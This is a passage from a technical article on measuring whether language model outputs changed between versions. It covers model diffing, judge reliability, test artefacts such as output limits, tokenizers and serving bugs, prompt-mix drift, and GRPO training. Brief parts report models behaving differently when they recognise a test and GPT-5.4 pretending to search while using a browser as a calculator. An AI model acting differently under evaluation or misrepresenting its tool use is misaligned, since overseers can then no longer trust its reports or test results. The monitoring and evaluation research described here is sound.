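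Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. They reported side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

### What internal features add

When a change doesn't show in the outputs, someone with access to the models can compare what happens inside them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, train a crosscoder, which finds the features that two models share and those that only one has, even when the models have different designs. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, it found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening that feature changed how the model answered questions about sensitive topics, which is better evidence of what the feature does than its label alone.

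Some features that seem exclusive to one model are false positives. In tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier designs but usually also produced more false positives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can change how a model represents a feature it already had, and that current methods can't distinguish such a change from a new feature. It recommends treating every apparently exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

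A simpler approach compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token in ordinary text. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the differences can reveal what a model learned from fine-tuning, even when the text is unrelated to that training. This comparison might have detected a growing preference for "goblin" long before the word became common in answers.

### Invented differences and unreliable judges

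Pope and colleagues instruct GPT-5 to describe the differences between two sets of texts, without giving it the option of reporting none. It will therefore propose a difference even if both sets come from the same model, and the test on new responses has to rule that difference out.

Pope and colleagues cite the Harry Potter result as evidence that their procedure doesn't report false differences, because none of the 135 descriptions about values and personality passed. This is encouraging, but the two models were not identical, so nobody knows how many real differences there were. Running the procedure on two samples from one model, as in Kaplan's null test, would measure the false alarm rate directly.

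Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a description can be accepted even if parts of it are wrong. Suppose GPT-5 writes that the new version uses more tables, longer sentences and a more cautious tone. If only the increase in tables is real, the judge can still separate the versions by looking for tables, and the whole description passes. Splitting the description into single claims and testing each one would help.

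The choice of judge also affects which descriptions are accepted. When Pope and colleagues repeated their analysis of the edited facts with three judges, the average number of accepted descriptions per prompt set was 29.3 with Qwen3-Next-80B, 16.7 with GPT-5 nano and 14.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All three judges rated training on reasoning traces as the largest change and forgetting Harry Potter as the smallest, but they often differed on which descriptions were strongest.

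A single judge can also be inconsistent. Kempf and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two travel articles that both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". It classified one as assuming a female reader and the other as neutral. In their main comparison, they randomised the order of the two responses so that a preference for the first one would not favour either model.

Human readers aren't a perfect standard either. Two researchers on Pope's team independently checked 60 descriptions from the persona trial and agreed with each other on 77 per cent of them. The model that had done the matching agreed with one researcher on 83 per cent and with the other on 77 per cent.

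The safest way to use an accepted description is to have a program count the feature it describes, as Kempf and colleagues did for tables and response length. The judge is then used only to find features to count.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Automated comparison is poor at finding rare habits. If one in 200 of the new version's responses mentions a goblin, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the 20 responses GPT-5 reads will include such a mention. Even then, GPT-5 would probably not identify a single mention as a pattern.

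The test on new responses is not very sensitive either. By Pope and colleagues' estimate, a description needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass their strictest threshold with 400 judgements, and 0.68 with 120. Suppose a share q of the new version's responses has a habit that the old version lacks. If the judge always recognises it and scores all other responses at random, then:

AUC = 0.5 + q/2

The habit would have to appear in 20 per cent of the new responses to produce a value of 0.60. A word count can detect a much rarer habit, because it adds no noise of its own. If 10 of 200 new responses contain "goblin" and none of 200 old ones do, the p-value is about 0.002.

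When a probe set contains no examples of a behaviour, the evaluator can still calculate how common it might be. If none of n independent responses show the behaviour, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. For 4,000 responses, that is about one in 1,333, so a service that sends a million responses a month could produce up to 750 examples a month. Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent, so the real limit is probably higher.

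Prompts that invite a behaviour can make it much easier to find. Kempf and colleagues asked the fine-tuned Gemma model questions such as what to wear to a wedding, and confirmed that it assumed the user was female. Only 57 of their 1,000 everyday prompts gave the model much opportunity to do this. Even on those, the assumption appeared in less than 7 per cent of responses, and no more often in the fine-tuned model than in the original. But an evaluator has to suspect the behaviour already to write such prompts. User complaints are a good way to learn what to test for, because users collectively read far more responses than any evaluator can sample.

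## Ruling out artefacts of the test

A change in the test can make outputs longer or stranger even if the model is the same. Researchers argued over this in 2023 after a study reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed greatly within three months.

### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered all four snapshots at the same time, so the researchers could give each one the same prompts at the same temperature (0.1). On every task they measured verbosity, the number of characters in a response, and mismatch, the share of prompts for which a model's two snapshots gave different final answers. Two responses with the same final answer count as a match even if their working differs.

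Some differences between two snapshots' answers are due to chance. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, two runs of GPT-3.5's March snapshot disagreed 2.8 per cent of the time, and two runs of its June snapshot disagreed 7.0 per cent of the time. Between March and June, 27 per cent of the answers changed, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

The length of responses changed dramatically on two mathematical tasks: deciding whether a number was prime and counting the happy numbers in an interval. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 13 (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1). The models were prompted to reason step by step.

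| Task | Model | Mean characters, March to June | Accuracy, March to June |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 638.3 to 3.9 | 84.0% to 51.1% |
| Prime numbers | GPT-3.5 | up 22% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | GPT-4 | 2,163.5 to 10.0 | 83.6% to 35.2% |
| Happy numbers | GPT-3.5 | up by over 60% | 30.6% to 48.2% |

GPT-4's June snapshot skipped the reasoning. Its responses averaged 3.9 characters, and the answer "[No]" alone has four. GPT-3.5 wrote more than before, and some of its responses about happy numbers reached the output limit before giving an answer. The measured increase in length was therefore too small, and some of the errors were just unfinished responses.

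### What the objections changed

The first version of the study tested only 500 prime numbers, so the correct answer was always "prime". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4's March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and its June snapshot almost always answered "composite". A change in the model's default guess had therefore looked like a collapse in ability.

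The later version, the source of the figures above, added 500 composites. Its results imply that the June snapshot correctly classified 2.4 per cent of the primes and 99.8 per cent of the composites. The same model could therefore have seemed hopeless or nearly perfect, depending on the mix of primes and composites in the test.

The March snapshot still scored 84.0 per cent on the mixed set, which it couldn't have done by always answering "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, so a program that checked only the last digit, and answered "prime" unless it was even or 5, would also score about 84 per cent on the mixed set. GPT-4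 may not have worked that way, but the score is only weak evidence that it could test for primes.

The second objection concerned programming problems. The prompt asked for code only, and in the first version of the study the researchers counted a response as a failure if it contained anything else. GPT-4's June snapshot had begun wrapping its code in the quotation marks that chat programs use to display code blocks. The share of responses that ran and passed the tests fell from 52 per cent for the earlier snapshot to 10 per cent for the June one. When the researchers removed the extra text before testing, the share instead rose from 52 to 70 per cent, so the model had become better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction.

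Neither objection casts doubt on the changes in length. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced GPT-4's bare yes-or-no answers, and a character count on a fixed set of prompts does not depend on the choice of numbers or the scoring of code. GPT-4's responses to the programming problems were about 20 per cent longer in June, partly because of the added marks and comments.

### Output limits

An output limit can hide an increase in response length, and raising the limit can create a false one. Suppose 90 of 100 responses take 300 tokens and the other ten would take 2,000. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the mean is 370. If the evaluator raises the limit to 4,000, the mean becomes 470, a rise of 27 per cent, even though the model has not changed. The evaluator can make the two rounds comparable by cutting the new responses at 1,000 tokens before counting.

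The actual limit on response length can differ from the one the evaluator sets. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of open models on the servers of many hosting companies. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut responses off below the limit they advertised. Other hosts returned empty or incomplete responses that had not reached any limit. If a host fixes such a fault between two rounds of testing, the mean response length rises. Models also occasionally got stuck repeating part of a response until they reached the limit, so raising the limit would lengthen those responses.

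The same problem affects tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks for agents, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its full run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens. Switching it on for the next round would probably make the recorded outputs longer.

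If the mean length rises while the share of cut-off responses falls, the limit is the likely cause.

### Answer extraction and automated judges

Many tests use a program to find the final answer in a response. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-3.5 in March 2023 tended to write "[No]" first, then reason through the question and conclude that the number was prime. The scoring counted the initial "[No]" as its answer. By June it reasoned first and answered last, so part of its rise in accuracy may come from this change in order.

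A program that extracts the text to be measured can also distort complexity measures. Suppose it extracts only what follows "Answer:" and uses the whole output when that label is missing. If a new model writes "Conclusion:" instead, the measured response might jump from 50 to 600 tokens, even though only one word of the output has changed.

Automated judges introduce another artefact, because language models that grade text often give longer answers higher grades. Grades for thoroughness may therefore rise when responses have only become wordier. Evaluators can test for this by adding padding to stored responses and having the judge grade them again. If padding that makes responses 20 per cent longer raises their grade by 0.3 points, the same increases in length and grade from a new model don't show that its responses are more thorough. Evaluators should also use the same judge in every round,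 because the choice of grading model can have a sizeable effect on a benchmark score, according to Epoch AI.

### Tokenizer changes

A tokenizer change can be hard to separate from a behavioural shift because both can raise the token count. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's new tokenizer can split the same text into more tokens, but Anthropic also says that the model thinks more at higher effort levels.

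Counting characters as well as tokens helps to separate longer text from a rise in tokens per character. Suppose the mean response grows from 400 to 560 tokens (40 per cent) and from 1,600 to 1,840 characters (15 per cent). The text is 15 per cent longer, and the number of tokens per character has risen by 22 per cent (1.40 / 1.15 = 1.22).

Part of the 22 per cent could still come from a change in content, because code and prose take different numbers of tokens per character. Counting the same stored text with both tokenizers rules this out. Simon Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* describes a tool that does this by sending the same text to Anthropic's token-counting service under different model names.

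### System prompts and default settings

Three changes affected the answers of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The word limits that Anthropic added to the system prompt applied from 16 to 20 April.

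Outputs from 12 April would probably have contained more reasoning than outputs from 1 April, because the default effort had gone back up. Comparing 1 April with 18 April would have mixed the effects of higher effort and the new word limits. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Customers who sent requests directly to the model were unaffected, so an evaluator could have located the problem by running the same prompts directly and through the product.

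Testers also change their settings from one model to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, with reasoning off for Claude 4, on again for Opus 4.6 and at maximum effort for Opus 4.7. Output lengths from those runs would be weak evidence of how the models' habits changed.

Even a simple test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run the same multiple-choice science test. Their default temperatures are 0, 0.5 or 1, and only two tell the model to think step by step. With one open model, different prompts and temperatures gave average scores from 74 to 80 per cent. That range was within the noise for a test of 198 questions, but Epoch AI did not report how these settings affected the length of the model's answers, which a request for step-by-step reasoning could easily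 change.

### Serving software

Faults in the software that runs a model can change the text it produces even when the weights stay the same. The change is real for people who use the service, but it is an artefact for any claim about the model itself, because the two rounds of testing ran under different conditions.

Two developers have traced mixed-language outputs to faults of this kind. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The fault affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September 2025. It did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, so comparing platforms would have pointed to Anthropic's servers.

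OpenAI found a different fault in Codex, a bug in constrained sampling (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). Constrained sampling restricts the tokens a model can choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug led to unusual sequences of tokens, after which the model sometimes switched language in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI believes it affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Reinforcement learning can also make a model mix languages, as it seems to have done with QwQ-32B-Preview, so counting foreign words isn't enough to identify the cause.

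To look for other causes, the Codex team compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months and found only two extra line breaks, which it judged harmless. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and removed those machines. Few outsiders could repeat these checks, but any evaluator can save the full text of every request and look for differences.

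A normal result on a second run does not rule out a serving fault. Anthropic's 2025 account describes a third bug, which affected how Claude selected tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated operations and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

For agents, the computer they work on also matters. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model attempted the same Terminal-Bench tasks under six limits on computing resources. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. The experiment didn't measure output length, but the strict limits stopped some runs partway through, so looser limits would probably make the average output longer.

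### Numerical precision

A change in number format can alter most of a model's responses. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits but round it differently. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tested a small model, TinyLlama, set to always choose the most likely token. Repeated runs in BF16 gave identical outputs, but the agreement rate between BF16 and FP16 was only 41 per cent. When the test kept the BF16 weights but did the calculations in 32 bits, the agreement rate with BF16 was 42 per cent, which suggests that rounding during the calculation causes the differences.

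*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study of rounding and hardware mentioned earlier, shows that the 9,000 tokens reported there are a standard deviation. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, the length of the response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens across the different set-ups in BF16. For a model of the same size that writes no long reasoning trace, the average was only 211 tokens.

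On a test with 30 such problems, the mean length would have a standard deviation of about 9,190 / √30, or 1,700 tokens, if the problems vary independently. Two rounds on different machines could easily differ by 2,000 tokens. But rounding has no obvious bias towards longer responses, so the differences should mostly cancel out over many problems and runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend either 32-bit calculations or several random samples per problem, with error bars.

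### Crossing old and new models with old and new test code

If both the model and the test have changed, the best control is to run each model with each version of the test code, including its prompts, settings and scoring. The figures in this invented example are mean tokens per response on the same probe set.

| | Old test code | New test code |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Old model | 400 | 460 |
| New model | 405 | 466 |

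Nearly all of the rise between the two routine results, from 400 to 466 tokens, comes from the new code, which adds 60 tokens with the old model and 61 with the new one. The new model adds only 5 or 6 tokens with either version of the code. An evaluator who had only the routine results would report that the new model's responses were 16.5 per cent longer.

The remaining increase of 1.25 per cent, from the new model, may be noise. If each comparison has a standard error of 2.5 per cent, as in the earlier example with 400 prompts, this increase is half a standard error, while the 15 per cent increase from the code is more than five. To find out which part of the code is responsible, the evaluator can introduce the changes one at a time, for example the output limit first and then the system prompt.

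The effects of the model and the scoring do not always simply add together. In the 2023 study's programming task, removing the extra text left the March snapshot of GPT-4 at 52 per cent but raised the June snapshot from 10 to 70 per cent. The June snapshot therefore scored 42 points lower than the March one with the extra text included, and 18 points higher with it removed. No single number describes the effect of the model here, so the evaluator has to report all four results.

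In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out half of this control on a large scale. They ran the same model on 50 programming tasks with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens as earlier ones without solving significantly more tasks. Users of such software usually blame the model when results get worse.

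Qwen Code sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a few extra steps add a lot of input tokens, and the doubling does not mean that the model wrote twice as much. An evaluator measuring output complexity should count only the tokens that the model writes. Software changes can also reduce token use. According to Tibo, version 0.45 of Codex cut it by about 10 per cent while performance stayed the same.

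Repeating every run after every change would be expensive, and some changes don't require it. Terminal-Bench uses version numbers to show which changes do. If the tasks, prompts or computing resources change, users need to run the models again. If only the scoring changes, they can regrade the stored results, and if only the documentation changes, the old results remain valid. The same rule works for complexity measures, because applying a new tokenizer or readability formula to old responses takes very little computation.

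The crossed control can't show whether a model answers differently when it recognises a test, because all four runs use test prompts. For example, a model might show more of its working if it treats a question as part of an exam. Evaluators can check for this by rewriting some prompts to look like ordinary requests and comparing the responses with those to the originals.

### When the old model is no longer available

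Providers eventually withdraw old snapshots. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept them for only a few months. Once a snapshot is withdrawn, the evaluator can no longer run the old model with the new code, the combination that gave 460 tokens in the example.

An evaluator who has kept the old code and the old responses can still make the most useful comparison. Running the new model with the old code gives 405 tokens, compared with 400 in the stored responses. This isolates the effect of the model if nothing else outside the code has changed, such as the provider's default settings or serving software.

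Stored responses also let others check the result. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and responses, and Narayanan and Kapoor used them in their criticism. Anyone can still apply a new measure to those texts, but they don't show how the March snapshot would have answered a different prompt.

An unchanged open-weight model can replace the missing one as a control. The evaluator keeps a copy, runs it on the same machine in every round and attributes any change in its outputs to the test. Suppose the control's mean response grows from 300 to 345 tokens when the evaluator switches to the new code, a rise of 15 per cent, while the tested service's mean grows from 400 to 466. Dividing 1.165 by 1.15 leaves an increase of about 1.3 per cent for the service. If the control always picks the most likely token and the hardware, batch size and number format stay fixed, its outputs should repeat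 exactly, so even one altered response is a reason to inspect the test.

The calculation assumes that the new code affects both models equally. That is reasonable for a change in how a program counts words, but less so for a new instruction such as "be thorough", which may change one model's outputs more than another's. Using several control models gives some idea of how much the effect varies. Control models cannot reveal a fault on the provider's servers, and one that the evaluator rents from a hosting company may change without notice.

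## Separating a changed model from changed prompts

Data drift, a change in the incoming prompts, can make outputs longer even when the test code hasn't changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift and distinguish it from conditional shift, in which the same input starts to produce a different result. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) points out that a frozen model can face covariate shift. An update to the model creates conditional shift.

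Data drift matters for live traffic, because users decide what to send, and for test sets whose owners replace some of the questions each round. It doesn't affect a fixed probe set, as long as the full text reaching the model also stays the same. But some products look up documents and attach extracts to each question. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that companies update these documents, so an identical question can arrive with different text attached.

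### Splitting a rise of 240 tokens

Suppose a model answers easy prompts in 200 tokens and hard ones in 1,000. In September, 20 per cent of prompts are hard, so the mean is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 360 tokens. In October, 40 per cent are hard and the mean rises to 520, although the model answers every prompt as it did before.

Suppose that answers to hard prompts also grow to 1,200 tokens. The October mean is then 600 tokens, 240 more than in September. If we change the prompts first and the model second, the prompts add 160 tokens and the model adds 80. If we change the model first, it adds 40 and the prompts add 200. The order matters because longer answers to hard prompts raise the mean more when hard prompts are common.

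A formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 avoids choosing an order by averaging the old and new values:

Prompt mix = Σ (new share − old share) × (old mean + new mean) / 2

Model change = Σ (new mean − old mean) × (old share + new share) / 2

Each sum runs over the groups of prompts.

| Group | Share of prompts | Mean tokens | Prompt mix | Model change |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
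| Easy | 80% to 60% | 200 to 200 | −0.2 × 200 = −40 | 0 |
| Hard | 20% to 40% | 1,000 to 1,200 | 0.2 × 1,100 = 220 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 |
| Total | | | 180 | 60 |

So 180 of the 240 extra tokens come from the change in the prompt mix and 60 from the change in the model. The two parts always add up to the full difference.

Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa*, apply the formula to the gap in life expectancy between Spanish women and men, who differ in education. They warn that the mix terms are meaningless for individual groups. In the example, it would be wrong to say that easy prompts shortened the average by 40 tokens, because subtracting 200 tokens from every length would change the easy term to 0 and the hard term to 180 without changing their total. The model terms don't have this problem, so an evaluator can report them for each group.

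The estimate of 60 tokens also needs a margin of error. If the evaluator samples 1,000 responses a month, and lengths have a standard deviation of 600 tokens for hard prompts and 100 for easy ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 91 tokens. The interval would be wider if a few heavy users sent the same template hundreds of times, because those prompts are not independent.

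### Choosing the groups

An overall average can't separate the effects of a changed model from those of changed prompts. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, reports that the average request grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, counting prompt and response together. Responses alone almost tripled in length, mostly because of reasoning tokens. Programming prompts, the main driver of growth in prompt length according to the study, are three to four times as long as general ones. OpenRouter's customers also choose between many models, and their choices will have changed in two years. Response lengths broken down by task and model would help separate these causes.

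Evaluators usually group prompts by topic, length or language. A program can count words and identify most languages reliably, but sorting by topic requires a classifier, which has to stay the same between rounds. The classifier should take only the prompt as input. If evaluators label a prompt hard because it got a long answer, a model that starts giving longer answers to the same prompts will seem to be receiving harder ones.

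When nobody knows the important topics in advance, a program can find groups from embeddings. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a system that does this:

1. Convert each text in the baseline to an embedding.
2. Divide the embeddings into k clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places each text with the nearest of k centres.
3. Keep the centres fixed and assign every new text to the nearest one.
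4. Compare the old and new shares of the clusters using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

This divergence is the entropy of the averaged shares minus the average of the two entropies. In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. For the change from 20 to 40 per cent hard prompts, it is 0.881 − 0.846 = 0.035. It measures only how far the mix has moved, so it would still be 0.035 if hard and easy prompts got equally long answers and the change in mix added no tokens.

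In tests on three datasets, using more than six to ten clusters did little to improve the system's sensitivity. Most of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and they report on 18 months of use by its customers. One customer monitored what people typed into the search bar of a design website, with 500,000 queries as the baseline and 1.3 million more over two and a half months. The divergence rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from a single cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. A change in how the company's data pipeline handled these queries had caused it, so the users may not have changed their habits.

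There is also evidence of drift in chatbot prompts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, into 12 consecutive periods between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared the periods using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar collections. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, compared with 0.96 between random samples, and it fell as the gap in time grew. The perplexity of the prompts changed little, so it would be a poor choice for monitoring this drift.

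In a sample of only 30 pairs of prompts, the later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, which could easily lengthen the answers. Differences between places were even larger, with an average score of 0.05, but language may explain part of this, since the study's example of a prompt from Paris is in French.

### Groups that are too coarse

The decomposition counts any change within a group as a change in the model. Suppose the hard prompts in the example ask for either small programs, which take 600 tokens, or large ones, which take 1,400. In September the two are equally common, so hard prompts average 1,000 tokens. If large programs make up three-quarters of the hard prompts in October, the average rises to 1,200. The formula would attribute 60 tokens to the model, although the model has not changed.

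Evaluators can test whether prompts drifted within the groups by splitting the groups further. If the share of the increase attributed to the model shrinks with each split, drift within the groups probably explains much of that share. However, small groups give noisy averages, and some will have no prompts in one of the months.

An alternative is to weight individual prompts, as Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) do in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They designed their method to explain why prediction models make more errors on new data, but the same weighting also works for response length. A classifier estimates from each prompt whether it came from September or October. With equal numbers of prompts from both months, each September response is weighted by the probability that its prompt came from October, and each October response by the probability that its prompt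 came from September, so prompts typical of only one month count for little.

In the original example, this weighting produces a shared mix with 28 per cent hard prompts. The model's change on that mix is 56 tokens, close to the 60 from Kitagawa's formula.

### Prompts with no baseline

New kinds of prompt are a harder problem. Suppose 10 per cent of users' requests in October are to analyse a spreadsheet, which nobody asked for in September, and these answers average 3,000 tokens. The other prompts have the same mix as before, and the average length of their answers has grown from 360 to 380 tokens. The overall mean is now 642 tokens, a rise of 282.

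Cai and colleagues compare the two periods only on inputs common to both and report the effect of new inputs as a separate term. Here the change on the shared inputs is 20 tokens, and the new spreadsheet requests add 262. The evaluator can't tell from the September data whether the model would have written less about a spreadsheet then, but can find out by sending the new requests to the old snapshot if it is still available.

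Fixed clusters can hide this problem. The program has to assign a spreadsheet request to one of the old clusters, perhaps the one for programming, and the long answers then look like a change in how the model handles programming. Recording each prompt's distance from the nearest cluster centre would show that the cluster now contains a new kind of prompt.

### Users who adapt to the model

A changed model can cause data drift by changing how people write prompts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to versions of the image generator DALL-E and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. Participants didn't know which version they had. Those using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 per cent longer than those using DALL-E 2, and the gap widened with practice. Because the assignment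 was random, the model must have caused the difference.

The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This produced 51 per cent of the improvement in image similarity, and the rest came from people adapting their prompts. The experiment covered one upgrade of an image generator, so the proportions may be quite different for text.

If chatbot users respond to an upgrade by writing more detailed requests, the decomposition will attribute the resulting longer answers to prompt mix. That is correct for measuring how the model responds to a given prompt. But an evaluator who wants to predict next month's bill should count the users' reaction as part of the upgrade's effect.

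Conversations also have a more direct feedback loop. From the second message on, the model's input includes its own earlier answers, so a wordier model lengthens its own inputs. Measuring responses to opening messages separately removes this effect.

### Probe sets and live traffic

A probe set holds the prompts constant, but it gradually stops resembling what people ask. It may also enter the training data, since developers often fine-tune models on real user prompts, and these can include the same 400 prompts that an evaluator sends every month. The model might then answer those prompts differently from others like them. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some prompts in reserve and running them only occasionally. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

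Many probe sets look like tests, and a model may treat a test differently from an ordinary request. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, mostly because of their format, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations.

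Live traffic reflects current use, but many things in it change at once. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The median variation in their rates was greater while one model was in service than between consecutive models. Updates to the system prompt caused some of the variation within a model's time in service, so users' prompts were not the only cause.

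Their main method combines the advantages of both approaches. They take recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. If an evaluator has both the old and new models respond to these conversations, the difference between their responses measures the effect of changing the model on current prompts, without needing groups. In the example, the old model would average 520 tokens on October's prompts and the new one 600.

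Replays introduce their own errors. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4, so that any remaining gap had to come from differences between the replay software and the live service. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Changes in the prompts alone would have made no prediction wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

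Old prompts are still useful to outsiders who can't see live traffic. Predictions of misbehaviour in the GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when based on recent ChatGPT traffic. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for response length.

### When the two disagree

| Probe set | Live traffic | Likely explanations |
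| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer | Longer | A change in the model or in the software that serves it |
| Unchanged | Longer | Data drift, a change affecting only prompts that the probe set lacks, or a new system prompt in the product |
| Longer | Unchanged | A change on prompts that few users send, a shift towards easier prompts that hides the growth, or a fault in the test code |

If output complexity has risen only on live traffic, replaying a sample of that traffic through the old and new models is the most direct way to tell whether the model or the prompts changed. Users switching to a different personality setting would also produce this increase, so the replay should keep each conversation's original system prompt.

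The two averages can rise by different amounts. In the worked example, the average for a probe set with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts would go from 600 to 700 tokens, while the average for live traffic went from 360 to 600. Comparing the same group of prompts in each source removes the discrepancy, because answers to hard prompts grew by 200 tokens in both. If those answers had grown by 200 tokens only in live traffic, the evaluator should suspect that the hard probes no longer resemble the hard questions people ask, or that the model has learned the probes.

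## Whether longer answers mean more reasoning

Once an evaluator has ruled out the test and the prompts as causes, any remaining growth in length comes from the model. This growth does not necessarily mean that the model is reasoning better. The best-studied case is the growth of answers during reinforcement learning, because researchers can change one part of the training formula and measure the effect on length and accuracy.

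### R1-Zero's growing answers

In 2025 the company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, which it had made by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training while its accuracy rose (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). It also started to correct itself partway through a problem, which became known as the "aha moment". DeepSeek attributed the extra length to learned habits of reflecting, checking and backtracking, according to *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025).

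Some of R1-Zero's self-correcting habits predate its reinforcement learning, although it is natural to interpret its longer answers as more reasoning, because the reward depended on the final answer and not on length. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 competition mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, and its answers already included phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but its self-corrections did not necessarily come with higher accuracy, so counting them is a poor way to measure reasoning.

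### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, it does the following:

1. The model writes a group of answers, say four.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which applies equally to all its tokens.
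4. It divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer.
5. It adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of answers with negative advantages less likely.

Leaving out some safeguards against large updates, training maximises this quantity:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ

G is the number of answers in the group, Lᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the new probability of token t in that answer divided by its old probability. The loss is −J.

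Suppose two of the four answers are right. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 and the wrong ones −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 400. The table also includes a version of the loss that divides by a constant, here 1,000, instead of the answer's length.

| Penalty | 100-token wrong answer | 400-token wrong answer |
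| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GRPO, per token | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| GRPO, whole answer | 1 | 1 |
| Constant divisor, per token | 0.001 | 0.001 |
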